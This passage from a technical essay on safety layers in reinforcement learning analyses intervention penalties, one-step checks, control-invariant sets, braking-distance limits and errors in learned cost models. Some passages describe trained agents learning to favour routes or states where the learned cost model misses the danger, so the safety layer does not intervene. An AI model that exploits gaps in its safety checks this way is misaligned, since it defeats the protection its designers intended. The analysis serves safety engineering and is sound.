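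The safety layer also complicates HIRO's relabeling, which replaces the subgoal in an old record with the one that best explains the recorded actions. In the corridor, the executed moves were 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which are the moves a robot with the subgoal +3.5 would make. If the records contain the executed moves, HIRO would tend to replace +5 with +3.5. The recorded reward would still be 2.5, including the penalty for two interventions, although the subgoal +3.5 would have caused none. The high-level policy would then learn to avoid the subgoal that solves the problem. Relabeling based on the proposed moves avoids this error, because five proposals of a full metre fit +5 better than +3.5.

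Relabeling changes only the subgoal, not the recorded number of interventions. A low-level policy that once swerved toward every wall may later drive straight, so old records can overstate how many interventions a subgoal would cause today. They can also understate it if the policy learns to drive faster and a subgoal that used to be harmless starts to trigger the safety layer.

### How an intervention penalty can teach avoidance

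Suppose a robot can reach its destination through a narrow doorway, for a task reward of 10, or by a longer route, for a reward of 8. Early in training it steers badly, and the safety layer corrects it six times in the doorway, so it gets through without touching the frame. With a penalty of 0.5 per intervention, the doorway route yields $10 - 3 = 7$, and the high-level policy learns to take the longer route. The robot then collects little new data on the doorway, so the high-level policy may keep avoiding it even after the low-level policy has learned to steer through it.

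In this example, any value of $\beta$ below one third would keep the doorway in use, and any value above zero would still favour the better subgoal in the corridor. But a designer who doesn't know the routes in advance can't work out these limits, and choosing $\beta$ then raises the same difficulty that Mestres and colleagues had with penalties in the reward.

The penalty also falls partly on the wrong policy. A flat agent is penalized for interventions on actions that it chose itself, but the high-level policy chooses only the subgoal and receives the same penalty whether the subgoal was dangerous or the low-level policy pursued it badly. Penalizing both levels would at least give the low-level policy an incentive to improve, though the high-level policy would still be penalized for the low-level policy's mistakes.

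Penalizing each correction in proportion to its size would help in the doorway. If the six corrections were only 0.05 each, a penalty of 0.5 per unit would reduce the reward by 0.15, and the robot would keep using the shortcut. But size is also a poor measure of danger, since a very small correction can keep a robot from driving off a ledge.

The case for reducing interventions is clearest when each one takes substantial resources. In their checklist for designers, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez recommend a human who can step in as the best safety mechanism where feasible, and add that it is important to keep interventions few. A correction by an automatic layer takes almost no resources, so the penalty on interventions serves mainly as a proxy for danger, and how well it works depends on how closely interventions track danger.

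### A power grid with a simulator in the safety check

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) replaces the learned cost model with a simulator. The task is to keep an electricity grid running for 200 steps in Grid2Op, a simulation environment for grid control. Each transmission line's load ratio is its current load divided by its thermal limit. A ratio above 1 means the line is overloaded, and the overload can spread to other lines and bring down the grid.

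The high-level policy can do nothing or disconnect one line from a short list. Before the action is executed, the simulator computes the load ratio of every line one step ahead, and the safety check vetoes the action if any ratio exceeds a threshold. The preprint is inconsistent about the threshold and about what replaces a vetoed action. In the main text, the threshold is usually 1.0, and the check looks for a safe action that differs from the proposal in as few controls as possible. In the appendix, the threshold is 0.98, and the replacement is to do nothing.

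Malik calls this arrangement hierarchical, but its lower level is the safety check itself, which has no subgoals and doesn't learn. The policy proposes an action at every step, so the system is closer to a flat agent with a safety layer than to the design of Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues. The policy also doesn't learn from vetoes, because Malik trains it on the environment's reward alone and adds the check when the policy runs.

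The next table gives the main results. On the small grid, Malik forced a line out of service and averaged the results over 20 episodes. On the large grid, Malik ran the agents trained on the small grid without retraining them.

| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Average peak load ratio | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Flat with check | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
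| Small grid, line outage | Hierarchical with check | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Check only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical without check | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical with check | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the full system did far better than the others. But the flat agent with the check had an average peak ratio of 1.14, well above the limit, even though Malik describes safety as an invariant that holds regardless of policy quality. The check can block a harmful action, but it can't undo an overload that an outage has already caused. If it replaces the blocked action with doing nothing, the overload may continue. The check's formula also leaves out random disturbances that affect the real next state, such as a sudden change in demand.

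It is hard to tell why the hierarchical agent did so much better than the flat one with the same check. Malik states that all variants share the same observations and actions, so the hierarchy can change little. Its advantage disappears on the large grid, where every variant survived all 200 steps and the flat agent without a check had a peak ratio of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full system. Malik averages over five episodes by default, too few to give a difference that small much weight, and these figures do not support the claim that flat agents also fail on the large grid. The check did lower the hierarchical agent's peak ratio from 0.98 to 0.87, with about one veto every sixteen steps. The preprint still contains an instruction to insert the charts, another reason to treat its numbers with caution.

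Malik's check uses the same simulator that then computes the outcome of the action, so unlike the layer of Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues, it does not depend on a learned model that could be wrong. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, or conservative approximations. A learned substitute would introduce prediction errors into the check.

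### The two limits named in the 2024 survey

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez name two limits of the design by Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues. The safety layer looks only one step ahead, so it can't intervene effectively when a constraint covers a long period. Its safety guarantee also depends heavily on how accurately its model predicts the next cost, and they note that the reliability of a deep neural network may be hard to assess.

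Malik's system shares the first limit but avoids the second in simulation. In a test on the small grid without forced outages, an agent that took random actions with the check in place survived an average of only 102 of 200 steps, while a trained agent with the same kind of check survived 188. Passing the check at each step was evidently not enough to keep the grid running. A possible reason is that disconnecting one line may be harmless, but disconnecting several in a row leaves too few to carry the load. Malik considers prediction over several steps an important next task, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

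The high-level policy partly compensates for this short-sightedness. It receives the number of interventions over a whole interval, so it can learn over many episodes which subgoals tend to end in a burst of corrections. However, the agent learns to avoid these subgoals only after they have led to trouble, and the task reward can outweigh what it has learned. The penalty also covers only the dangers that the layer reacts to. If the robot picks up speed without triggering the layer, and the layer intervenes once just before an unavoidable crash, the high-level policy receives a penalty of 0.5 for that interval, the same as for one harmless correction in the doorway.

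Errors in the cost model can do more damage when a two-level agent is penalized for interventions. Suppose two routes earn the same task reward, and the model detects the danger on one but misses it on the other. Only the first route triggers interventions, so training steers the high-level policy toward the second, where the layer offers no protection. If the agent crashes there, it learns to avoid that route only if the crash lowers the task reward or the designer also penalizes actual violations.

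In their checklist, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say a layer that learns when to intervene can't guarantee safety, especially while it is still learning. Training it on existing data first could make it safer. For a layer based on formal verification, they require that the current state and action be enough to detect a violation, and that some action or sequence of actions can still lead back to safety.

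## Why a one-step check cannot enforce long-horizon constraints

Malik's results on the power grid suggest that accurate predictions of the next step are not enough to keep a system safe. Even a safety layer whose cost model always predicts the next value of the safety signal exactly can accept an action that makes a violation inevitable, so this problem is separate from prediction error.

- Premise 1: The layer accepts an action whenever the next state is within the limit.
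- Premise 2: Some states within the limit lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.
- Premise 3: An agent that could still stay safe indefinitely can enter one of these doomed states in a single step.
- Premise 4: The policy sometimes proposes the action that takes it there.
- Conclusion: The layer sometimes accepts an action after which no later correction can prevent a violation.

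Premise 1 is just the definition of a one-step check. Premises 2 and 3 depend on the environment, holding for almost anything with momentum but failing for a robot that can stop instantly. Premise 4 is hard to rule out during training, because an exploring agent tries actions partly at random. HIRO's intrinsic reward makes premise 4 more likely to hold, because the reward is higher when the low-level policy closes the distance to the target quickly. A trained policy may have learned to avoid such actions, but in that case the policy, rather than the safety layer, prevents the violation.

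With a one-step check, an agent can satisfy its constraint at every step until it reaches a state where no action satisfies it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this the infeasibility phenomenon. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention only long-term constraints when they criticise the one-step layer, but the argument applies equally to a limit as simple as "do not touch the wall".

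### A car eight metres from a wall

A car is 8 metres from a wall and moving toward it at 6 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and its policy chooses a new acceleration every half second. The safety signal is the distance to the wall, which must not fall below zero. A car moving at speed $v$ with maximum braking rate $b$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. This car needs 36/4 = 9 metres and has only 8, so it will hit the wall whatever acceleration the policy chooses.

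In a step of length $\Delta$ with acceleration $a$, the car covers $v\Delta + a\Delta^2/2$. The table compares full acceleration with full braking.

| After step | Distance, accelerating (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance, braking (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 7 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | crash | – | 1.25 | 3 |
| 4 | – | – | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | crash | – |

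Full acceleration passes the one-step check twice, because the car is still short of the wall after each of the first two steps. On the third step no action passes, because the car has 1 metre left and would cover 3.75 metres even with full braking. If it brakes from that point on, it hits the wall at about 7.7 m/s. Braking from the start would still have led to a crash, but at 2 m/s and with a fifteenth of the energy, so the check permitted two actions that made the crash much worse.

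A four-step check would also miss the danger. Under full braking, the bumper reaches the wall after four steps with the car still moving at 2 m/s, and the distance falls below zero only on the fifth. Full braking therefore stays within the limit for all four steps that the check covers.

The fatal action came half a second earlier, when the car may have been 10.75 metres from the wall at 5 m/s and needed only 6.25 metres to stop. Full acceleration for one step took it to 8 metres and 6 m/s. The one-step check accepted this action because the car had not yet reached the wall. A check would have had to look six steps ahead to reject it.

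A one-step check on distance works poorly because an action barely changes the distance within one step. At 6 m/s the car covers 3 metres per step, and the choice of acceleration changes this by at most 25 centimetres either way. In the braking task that Yang, Zheng and colleagues simulate, the action has no effect on the next distance, because their equations compute it from the current speed and the action changes only the next speed. A one-step check on distance would therefore accept either every action or none.

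Shorter steps do not help with this. If the car's policy acted every 0.05 seconds, it could respond sooner, but each check would cover only a tenth as much time.

### Irrecoverable states and control-invariant sets

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Its example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop. An engineer can usually list the violations in advance, but listing the irrecoverable states is harder because it requires knowing how the system moves.

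The opposite notion is the control-invariant set, the kind of region that Krasowski and colleagues computed for their pendulum and drone. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the definition. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, a set of states $S$ is control-invariant when

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an allowed action } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in S.$$

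The states in which the car is parked short of the wall form a simple control-invariant set, because the car can stay parked. For a system without random disturbances, the largest such set within the limits contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, in systems with chance events, no fixed policy can guarantee staying safe forever from a state outside this largest control-invariant set. If some policy could, all the states it might visit would form a control-invariant set. Adding them to the largest such set would enlarge it, which is a contradiction.

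A one-step check is sufficient when the permitted set is control-invariant and the agent starts inside it. From every state in such a set, at least one action keeps the agent in the set, so the layer can always choose a permitted action. The layer needs to check only one step ahead because whoever constructed the set has already done the long-term reasoning.

### The same car with a braking-distance limit

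For the car, the right set follows from the formula for braking. Instead of requiring the distance $d$ to be at least zero, the designer requires

$$d \ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Full braking always preserves this condition. In one step the car covers $v\Delta - b\Delta^2/2$, and the distance it needs for stopping shrinks by the same amount:

$$\frac{v^2 - (v - b\Delta)^2}{2b} = v\Delta - \frac{b\Delta^2}{2}.$$

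If the car had enough room before the step, it has enough room afterwards. If it stops during the step, it stops at or before the wall. So at least one action always passes, and the permitted set is control-invariant.

At 10.75 metres from the wall and 5 m/s, full acceleration now fails the check, because it would leave the car 8 metres from the wall when it needs 9 to stop. The nearest acceleration that passes is about 1.37 m/s², which takes the car to 8.08 metres at 5.68 m/s, with just enough room to stop. If the policy keeps proposing full acceleration, the layer replaces it with full braking from then on. The car stops with its bumper at the wall, so a real car would need a safety margin.

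The new limit cannot keep the car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 6 m/s from crashing. Even under full braking, the car remains one metre short of the distance it needs to stop, so no action passes at any step. But the layer now detects the problem on the first step instead of the third. If a fallback policy then brakes at once, the car hits the wall at 2 m/s.

Control engineers often add a limit on how quickly the agent may use up its room. They describe the permitted set with a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In the discrete-time version that Schoellig and colleagues present, an action passes if

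$$h(s_{t+1}) \ \ge\ h(s_t) - \alpha\big(h(s_t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that never exceeds its argument. For the car, $h$ can be $d - v^2/(2b)$, the room left over after braking. Suppose the car may lose at most 10 percent of it per step, the rate that Yang, Zheng and colleagues use in their own task. At 10.75 metres and 5 m/s it has 4.5 metres to spare and must keep at least 4.05, so it already has to brake at about 1.6 m/s². It slows down earlier than the wall strictly requires, which avoids an emergency stop later.

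The distance limit also has to match the car's brakes. In Yang, Zheng and colleagues' task, the car brakes at up to 10 m/s², so the correct minimum distance is $0.05v^2$. They also tried $0.5v^2$, which requires 50 metres at 10 m/s when 5 would be enough, and found it too strict. A factor below 0.05 would understate the stopping distance and bring back the original problem.

Few systems have a formula this simple. The largest control-invariant set can in principle be computed on a grid of states, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Schoellig and colleagues note. At 100 grid points per variable, the car has 10,000 states and a drone with twelve variables has $10^{24}$. This growth is why researchers are interested in methods that learn or approximate a longer check.

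The braking-distance limit also needs speed as an input. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) tested shields in a racing game where the sensors reported grass ahead, to the left and to the right, but not the car's speed or the friction of the track. With perfect sensors, an agent whose shield simply rejected unsafe actions had normalised violation scores of 0.84 and 0.67 on two tracks, worse than the 0.60 and 0.55 of an agent without a shield. They attribute this to the missing information about inertia, and argue that an agent in this position has to act a little unsafely to learn.

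### A budget for a whole episode

Some constraints cover many steps. Suppose the total cost of a 1,000-step episode must not exceed 25. A one-step check with no memory can only compare each step's cost with a fixed limit, and to guarantee the total, that limit has to be 25/1,000 = 0.025. The check would then stop a robot from crossing a wet patch once, at a cost of 1, even though the budget allows 25 such steps.

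A looser per-step limit can let the total exceed the budget. With a limit of 0.05, the total can reach 50. A limit of 1 allows the robot to cross the patch, but it also allows that cost on every step, for a total of 1,000, forty times the budget. If every step costs either 0 or 1, any limit below 1 forbids every costly step, and any limit of 1 or more permits all of them.

The check needs the remaining budget as an input, as in the state-wise version of the constraint that Wachi and colleagues describe. The layer then rejects any action whose cost exceeds that budget. This would keep the total cost within 25 as long as the agent can always avoid further costs.

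A kiln might give off one unit of fumes per step, in firings that last ten steps and cannot be interrupted. If five units of its allowance are left, the first step of a new firing passes the check, but the kiln exceeds the allowance five steps later. Starting the firing makes the state irrecoverable, as accelerating did for the car. The limit therefore has to allow a firing to start only when at least ten units are left, just as the car's limit has to account for braking distance.

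Even with a correct limit, the check does not spread the budget over the episode. An agent can use all 25 units in its first 25 steps and then has to avoid every step that incurs a cost for the remaining 975, including one that would have taken it to its goal. In that case, the agent satisfies the constraint but fails the task. Deciding when a cost is worth incurring requires planning over the episode, which a minimal correction to a single action does not provide.

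An ordinary CMDP limits only the average cost over episodes, and no check on a single action can establish whether episodes below the limit will offset one above it. A layer that enforces the limit of 25 in every episode satisfies this constraint but is stricter than necessary. Schoellig and colleagues describe the CMDP as a relaxed form of safety that replaces strict invariance with a guarantee about long-run averages or probabilities.

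### Quick systems and slack

Dalal and colleagues anticipated much of this when they assumed that physical systems respond quickly and that some slack in the limit is enough. In effect, they deny premise 2 by assuming that, with enough slack, a state that passes the check is always recoverable.

They distinguish first-order systems, where the action sets the rate at which the signal changes, from second-order systems, where the action sets a force and the object keeps moving after the force stops. Their ball is first-order because the agent chooses its velocity directly and can halt it almost at once, while their spaceship is second-order. They gave the ball a slack of 0.1 on each side of a region of width 1, twice the slack they gave the spaceship.

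Their tests had no violations, so the slack was sufficient for the speeds these objects reached. Both simulations also include damping, which slows a moving object without any action by the agent. A faster or heavier vehicle needs more slack, and the amount needed grows with the square of the speed. The car with brakes of 2 m/s² needs 1 metre of slack at 2 m/s and 16 metres at 8 m/s.

The fixed slack has to be large enough for the car's top speed, and it applies at every lower speed too. A car moving at 1 m/s could stop within 25 centimetres, but it would still have to stay 16 metres from the wall, so it could never park any closer. The tasks that Dalal and colleagues chose do not show this disadvantage, because their targets are well inside the permitted region. A limit that varies with speed, like the braking-distance rule, avoids the problem.

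Slack also works only if the layer responds correctly once the car has entered the reserved zone. At 17 metres and 8 m/s, even full braking takes the car to 13.25 metres, so no action can maintain a slack of 16 metres. The car can still stop in time, but only if it brakes fully from that moment. The formula of Dalal and colleagues would probably achieve this in such a simple case, because its output exceeds the car's maximum braking and the car therefore brakes fully. In general, the layer needs a fallback policy.

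The reply is therefore sound for systems with limited speed, strong actuators and fixed boundaries, if the designer can accept the lost space. A robot arm that moves slowly between fixed obstacles is a good example.

### Obstacles that move

Suppose the car is travelling at 4 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It stops in two seconds and 4 metres, so it can avoid a wall 5 metres away. If the obstacle is instead a cart approaching at 3 m/s, the cart covers 6 metres in those two seconds, so the car needs 10 metres to stop before they collide. Even if the car stops in time, the cart keeps coming and may hit it, so the parked states, which are the simplest control-invariant set for a fixed wall, are no longer control-invariant.

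Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) acknowledges a similar limit in the method it presents, ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold). ATACOM gives the agent only actions that are safe at that moment, rather than correcting unsafe ones. It does this by allowing motion only along the surface on which the constraints hold, much as a point moving along the surface of a sphere stays on the sphere. Robots trained this way in simulated air hockey still committed small violations, because a digital controller acts at intervals.

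The developers say the safety layer does not solve the safety problem. They can enforce constraints at each step when the constraints depend on things the robot controls, such as its joint positions, but they cannot guarantee that the whole trajectory will be safe when other agents are involved. Their example is a prey animal that avoids each predator at every step while the group manoeuvres it into a trap.

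A single predator can trap its prey if the terrain favours it. For example, the prey might flee into a dead-end passage ten steps long, with the predator two steps behind at the same speed. Each step further in keeps the distance constant and passes the check, but at the end no safe move remains. The prey was already trapped when it entered. Extra distance from the predator only delays the outcome, because the predator can wait at the entrance.

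Control theory has a stricter definition for such cases. A set is robustly invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the agent in the set under any disturbance within stated bounds. Schoellig and colleagues note that reachability methods can compute such sets against an adversary. The guarantee depends on the bounds, so a car that is safe from carts moving at 3 m/s may not be safe from one moving at 6 m/s.

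### How many steps ahead are enough

If checking one step ahead is not enough, a designer can check several. Thomas and colleagues argue that relatively few are needed in practice. They assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps $H^*$, whatever the agent does. A planner that has a perfect model and looks at least $H^*$ steps ahead can then detect every irrecoverable state.

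For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, the horizon is the time it takes to brake to a stop. At 6 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², that is three seconds, or six half-second steps. At 30 m/s it is 15 seconds, which is 30 half-second steps, or 300 steps if the policy acts every 0.05 seconds. Thomas and colleagues want the horizon to be as short as possible because a learned model bases each prediction on the previous one, so errors accumulate.

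Their own method trains the policy on imagined sequences of steps and has no separate safety layer. Once an imagined sequence reaches a violation, the agent receives a penalty of $C$ at every step from then on. They prove that the best policy in this setting always prefers a safe action to an unsafe one if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The penalty has to grow with the horizon because the agent can collect rewards until the violation occurs, and discounting shrinks whatever comes later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of 10 requires a penalty above 0.11 and a horizon of 100 requires one above 1.73.

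Thomas and colleagues used a horizon of 10 in all their experiments, after finding that it worked slightly better than 5. Their simulated robots run on one, two or four legs, and a violation usually means that the robot falls over. A short horizon is reasonable for falls, since a robot that loses its balance soon hits the ground. Other dangers take far longer to appear. A drone with a 30-minute battery that flies straight out to sea passes the point of no return after 15 minutes and crashes 15 minutes later. At ten decisions per second, $H^*$ is about 9,000 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula requires a penalty of around $10^{39}$.

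A designer who already knows a small control-invariant set can use a limited lookahead to extend it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that also accepts states outside such a set if the agent can recover within a fixed number of steps. For the car, the small set could be all parked states, and six steps of lookahead would cover speeds up to 6 m/s. This check rejects a state if the car can't stop in time, unlike a check that only looks for a collision within the next few steps.

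Yang, Zheng and colleagues measured what happens without such an end condition. In their braking task, a controller plans ahead and tries to brake as little as possible, and its collision constraint covers only the next $n$ steps. When $n$ was small, the car began to brake too late and crashed even from some states in which it could have stopped. As $n$ increased, fewer states passed the check, but the car stayed safe from more of them. At $n = 10$, the states that passed were nearly identical to those from which the car stayed safe, and both sets matched the largest possible safe set. Ten steps in this task last one second, which is long enough for the car to brake to a stop from 10 m/s.

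In a more complicated environment, each extra step can be expensive. Yang, Marra and colleagues tested this in a version of Pacman, where the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid and has to avoid moving ghosts. Their shield computes the probability that each action is safe and adjusts the policy accordingly:

$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}\,|\,s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\,|\,s)}\;\pi(a|s).$$

The denominator is the average safety of the policy's actions in that state. If the policy picks two actions equally often and they are safe with probability 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. The shielded policy then picks them with probability 0.75 and 0.25, so the riskier action becomes less likely but remains possible.

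To look two steps ahead, the shield assumes that the agent moves and then stands still, while the ghosts may go to any neighbouring cell. The table gives results for different horizons. Return and violations are normalised, and violations are cumulative over training.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (s) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
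| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

The circuit is the compiled form of the shield's logical rules, and its size determines how long an evaluation takes. The second step reduced violations by about a fifth and the third by another eighth, while the return rose slightly. The two-step scores match those that Yang, Marra and colleagues report elsewhere for the game with one ghost and perfect sensors, where a score of 1 stands for 7,000 violations. If the horizon test used that version, the agent committed about 5,700 violations with one step and 4,000 with three, compared with 6,400 without a shield.

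Some of the improvement may come from better sensing. The one-step shield's four sensors cover only the adjacent cells, so a ghost two cells away can move into the same cell as the agent without warning. The two-step shield's twelve sensors would detect that ghost. The assumption that the agent stands still after its first move is also crude, because it makes a position look dangerous even when the agent could walk away.

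Yang, Marra and colleagues do not report return or violations for four steps. At 27 seconds per evaluation, one evaluation for each of the 600,000 training steps would take more than six months.

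## How errors in the learned cost model break the guarantee

In the example of the car and the wall, the check failed even though it used the exact distance after each step. A layer with a learned cost model can also fail at the simpler job of keeping the next value of the safety signal within its limit. This is the other limitation that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez named for the two-level agent.

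### The limit that the layer actually enforces

Let $c(s,a)$ be the true value of the safety signal after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat c(s,a)$ the model's prediction. Suppose the model never underestimates by more than $\varepsilon$, so that $c - \hat c \le \varepsilon$. If some action passes the check, the layer executes an action $a^*$ whose predicted value is at most $C$. Therefore

$$c(s,a^*) = \hat c(s,a^*) + \big[c(s,a^*) - \hat c(s,a^*)\big] \le C + \varepsilon.$$

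If the limit is 30 degrees and predictions can be up to 2 degrees too low, the layer guarantees only that the true value will not exceed 32 degrees. Predictions that are too high do not affect this bound, but they cause needless corrections.

In the earlier projection example, the signal was 0.7, the limit was 1.0 and the model's slope was $g = (0.4, 0.2)$. The layer replaced the proposal $(1.0, 0.5)$ with $(0.6, 0.3)$. If the true slope is $(0.6, 0.2)$, the replacement takes the signal to $0.7 + 0.36 + 0.06 = 1.12$, which breaks the limit. The original proposal would have taken it to 1.4, so the correction still removed most of the excess. With the true slope, the layer would have chosen $(0.4, 0.3)$.

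The same error also lets violations through. The proposal $(0.5, 0.4)$ has a predicted signal of 0.98 and passes unchanged, but its true signal is 1.08. In this state, the model's error is 0.2 times the first component of the action. If that component is at most 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the layer guarantees only that the true signal is at most 1.2.

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) derives a similar result for a learned barrier function $B$, which is zero or negative in safe states. With a learning error of $\varepsilon$, the region in which the controller can keep the system grows to

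$$B(x) \le \frac{2\beta}{1-\beta}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant below 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the overshoot is twice the learning error, and at $\beta = 0.9$ it is eighteen times as large.

### Why a low training error is not enough

Training minimises the average squared error over the logged steps, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the largest underestimate in any state the agent will visit. $\varepsilon$ can be much larger than the average error. Suppose the model is off by 0.01 in 9,990 logged steps and by 1.0 in the other ten. The root mean squared error is 0.033, but $\varepsilon$ may be 1.0.

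A mean squared error of $m$ limits how common large errors are, since at most a fraction $m/\varepsilon^2$ of the logged steps can have an error above $\varepsilon$. With $m = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that fraction is 1 percent, so a 1,000-step episode could contain ten such errors even if it closely resembled the data.

Bounding the error at every state requires knowing how fast it can change between logged points. Suppose the error is at most 0.02 at each logged point and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The error is then at most 0.1 within 0.04 of any logged point. For six state and action variables, each between 0 and 1, a regular grid needs about 900 million points to cover every input this closely. Dalal and colleagues note that a neural network may have no reasonable limit on how fast its output changes, and Zhao and colleagues, in their survey, call assumptions of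 this kind hard to verify in practice.

A more accurate model can produce a worse safety layer. This happened when Dalal and colleagues held one random action throughout each data-gathering episode, and they concluded that broad exploration during data collection matters more than the model's accuracy. The reason may be that a ship under constant thrust soon moves in the direction of that thrust, so the learned effect of the action can include the ship's drift. The model then predicts the next position well while the thrust stays constant, but overestimates the effect of suddenly changing it.

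Replacing the next-step model with a cost critic does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which learns a cost critic and repeatedly adjusts the action to lower the predicted cost. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a formal guarantee for USL would need a perfect critic, and it is hard to prove that a critic is perfect. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) makes a similar criticism of some earlier model-free methods. Critics also learn from their own estimates for later states, so errors can spread from one state to another, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes as a source of instability in complex environments.

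*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for its learned filter to stay safe, but leaves the extension to uncertain systems for future work.

### Half of the corrected steps may be violations

Dalal and colleagues' formula puts every corrected action exactly on the predicted limit, so any underestimate of the cost causes a violation. If underestimates and overestimates are equally likely, half of the corrected steps exceed the limit. A more accurate model makes these violations smaller, but no less frequent if its errors are still evenly split.

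An action predicted to be well within the limit can stay within it despite a prediction error. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. An action with a predicted signal of 0.85 never breaks the limit, one at 0.95 breaks it a quarter of the time, and one at 1.0 breaks it half the time.

A robot with twenty corrections per episode would average ten violations. If the errors were independent, about one episode in a million would have no violations. In practice, a model tends to make similar mistakes in neighbouring states, so a robot moving along a wall may stay slightly over the limit for one long stretch and slightly under it for another.

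The figure of one half is only a rough guide. The layer intervenes when the predicted cost is high, and some predictions are high because the model overestimated the cost, so violations after a correction are somewhat rarer than that. Training can make violations more common. If risky actions earn more reward, the policy learns to use them in states where the model underestimates their cost, because the layer does not stop it there.

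The 2018 tests recorded no violations, but they could not have shown this effect. In the ball tasks, the layer enforced a limit 0.1 tighter than the one used to count violations, so the ball could have crossed the layer's limit after half of the corrections without adding to the count. Such slack helps only if it is larger than the model's error.

Choosing a random safe action instead of the nearest one should also help, because a random one usually lies some distance inside the limit. Krasowski and colleagues found other advantages of random replacement, but they used known equations of motion, so they did not test how it performs when the model has errors.

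### Five sources of error

**Linearisation.** A linear model is usually accurate for small actions and less so for large ones. If $M$ is the greatest curvature of the cost as the action changes, a linear approximation around the zero action has an error of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert a \rVert^2.$$

With $M = 0.4$, this is 0.05 for an action of length 0.5, 0.2 for length 1 and 0.8 for length 2. Dalal and colleagues defend their choice of a linear model by pointing out that such models work well in fields like aircraft design. But engineers there usually linearise around steady flight, while an exploring agent uses the full range of its controls.

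Zhao and colleagues also survey Lyapunov-based Policy Gradient, which linearises around the proposed action, so its error grows with the size of the correction. They still consider the error too large to ignore for most constraints of that type.

If the learned slope has the wrong sign, the safety layer's corrections push the signal further past the limit. Suppose the signal is at 1.05, the limit is 1.0 and the policy proposes an action of zero. The true slope is 0.5, but the model's slope is −0.5. The multiplier is $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$, so the layer executes an action of 0.1 and the signal rises to 1.10. If the policy keeps proposing zero, each correction doubles the excess, and the next one raises the signal to 1.20. Such errors are most likely where the effect of an action reverses. For example, a leg torque that pushes a robot forward while its foot is on the ground may have a quite different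 effect when the foot is in the air.

A slope near zero produces a large correction, such as the earlier replacement of $(1.0, 0.5)$ with $(-3, -1.5)$. If the motors accept only values between −1 and 1, the robot executes $(-1, -1)$, and the predicted signal is still 0.09 over the limit. The correction can also point in the wrong direction, because an error of 0.02 can reverse the sign of a slope of 0.01, though it changes a slope of 0.4 by only 5 percent.

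Some costs provide no useful slope. For example, a cost that is 1 inside a danger zone and 0 outside it has a slope of zero everywhere except at the edge, where the slope is undefined. Gorbov and colleagues left Safe HIRO out of their comparison because it requires a known, differentiable cost function, and the cost functions in their tasks are not differentiable and the agents have no prior knowledge of them.

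An error in a sensor reading carries over in full to the model's prediction, because the model adds a predicted change to the current reading. If a thermometer reads half a degree too low, the predicted temperature will be too low by the same amount. In their ball tasks, Dalal and colleagues gave the agent a noisy reading of the target's position, but the reading of the ball's own position, which determines the safety signal, had no noise.

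The guarantee can fail if the dynamics change after the designer collects the training data. Suppose a fan lowered the temperature by two degrees per unit of speed at that time, but dust has since halved its effect. To remove a predicted excess of three degrees, the layer adds 1.5 units of fan speed. This lowers the temperature by only 1.5 degrees, leaving it 1.5 degrees over the limit. A growing gap between predictions and readings would reveal the change. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues suggest that designers keep checking for such errors and correcting the model even after training has finished.

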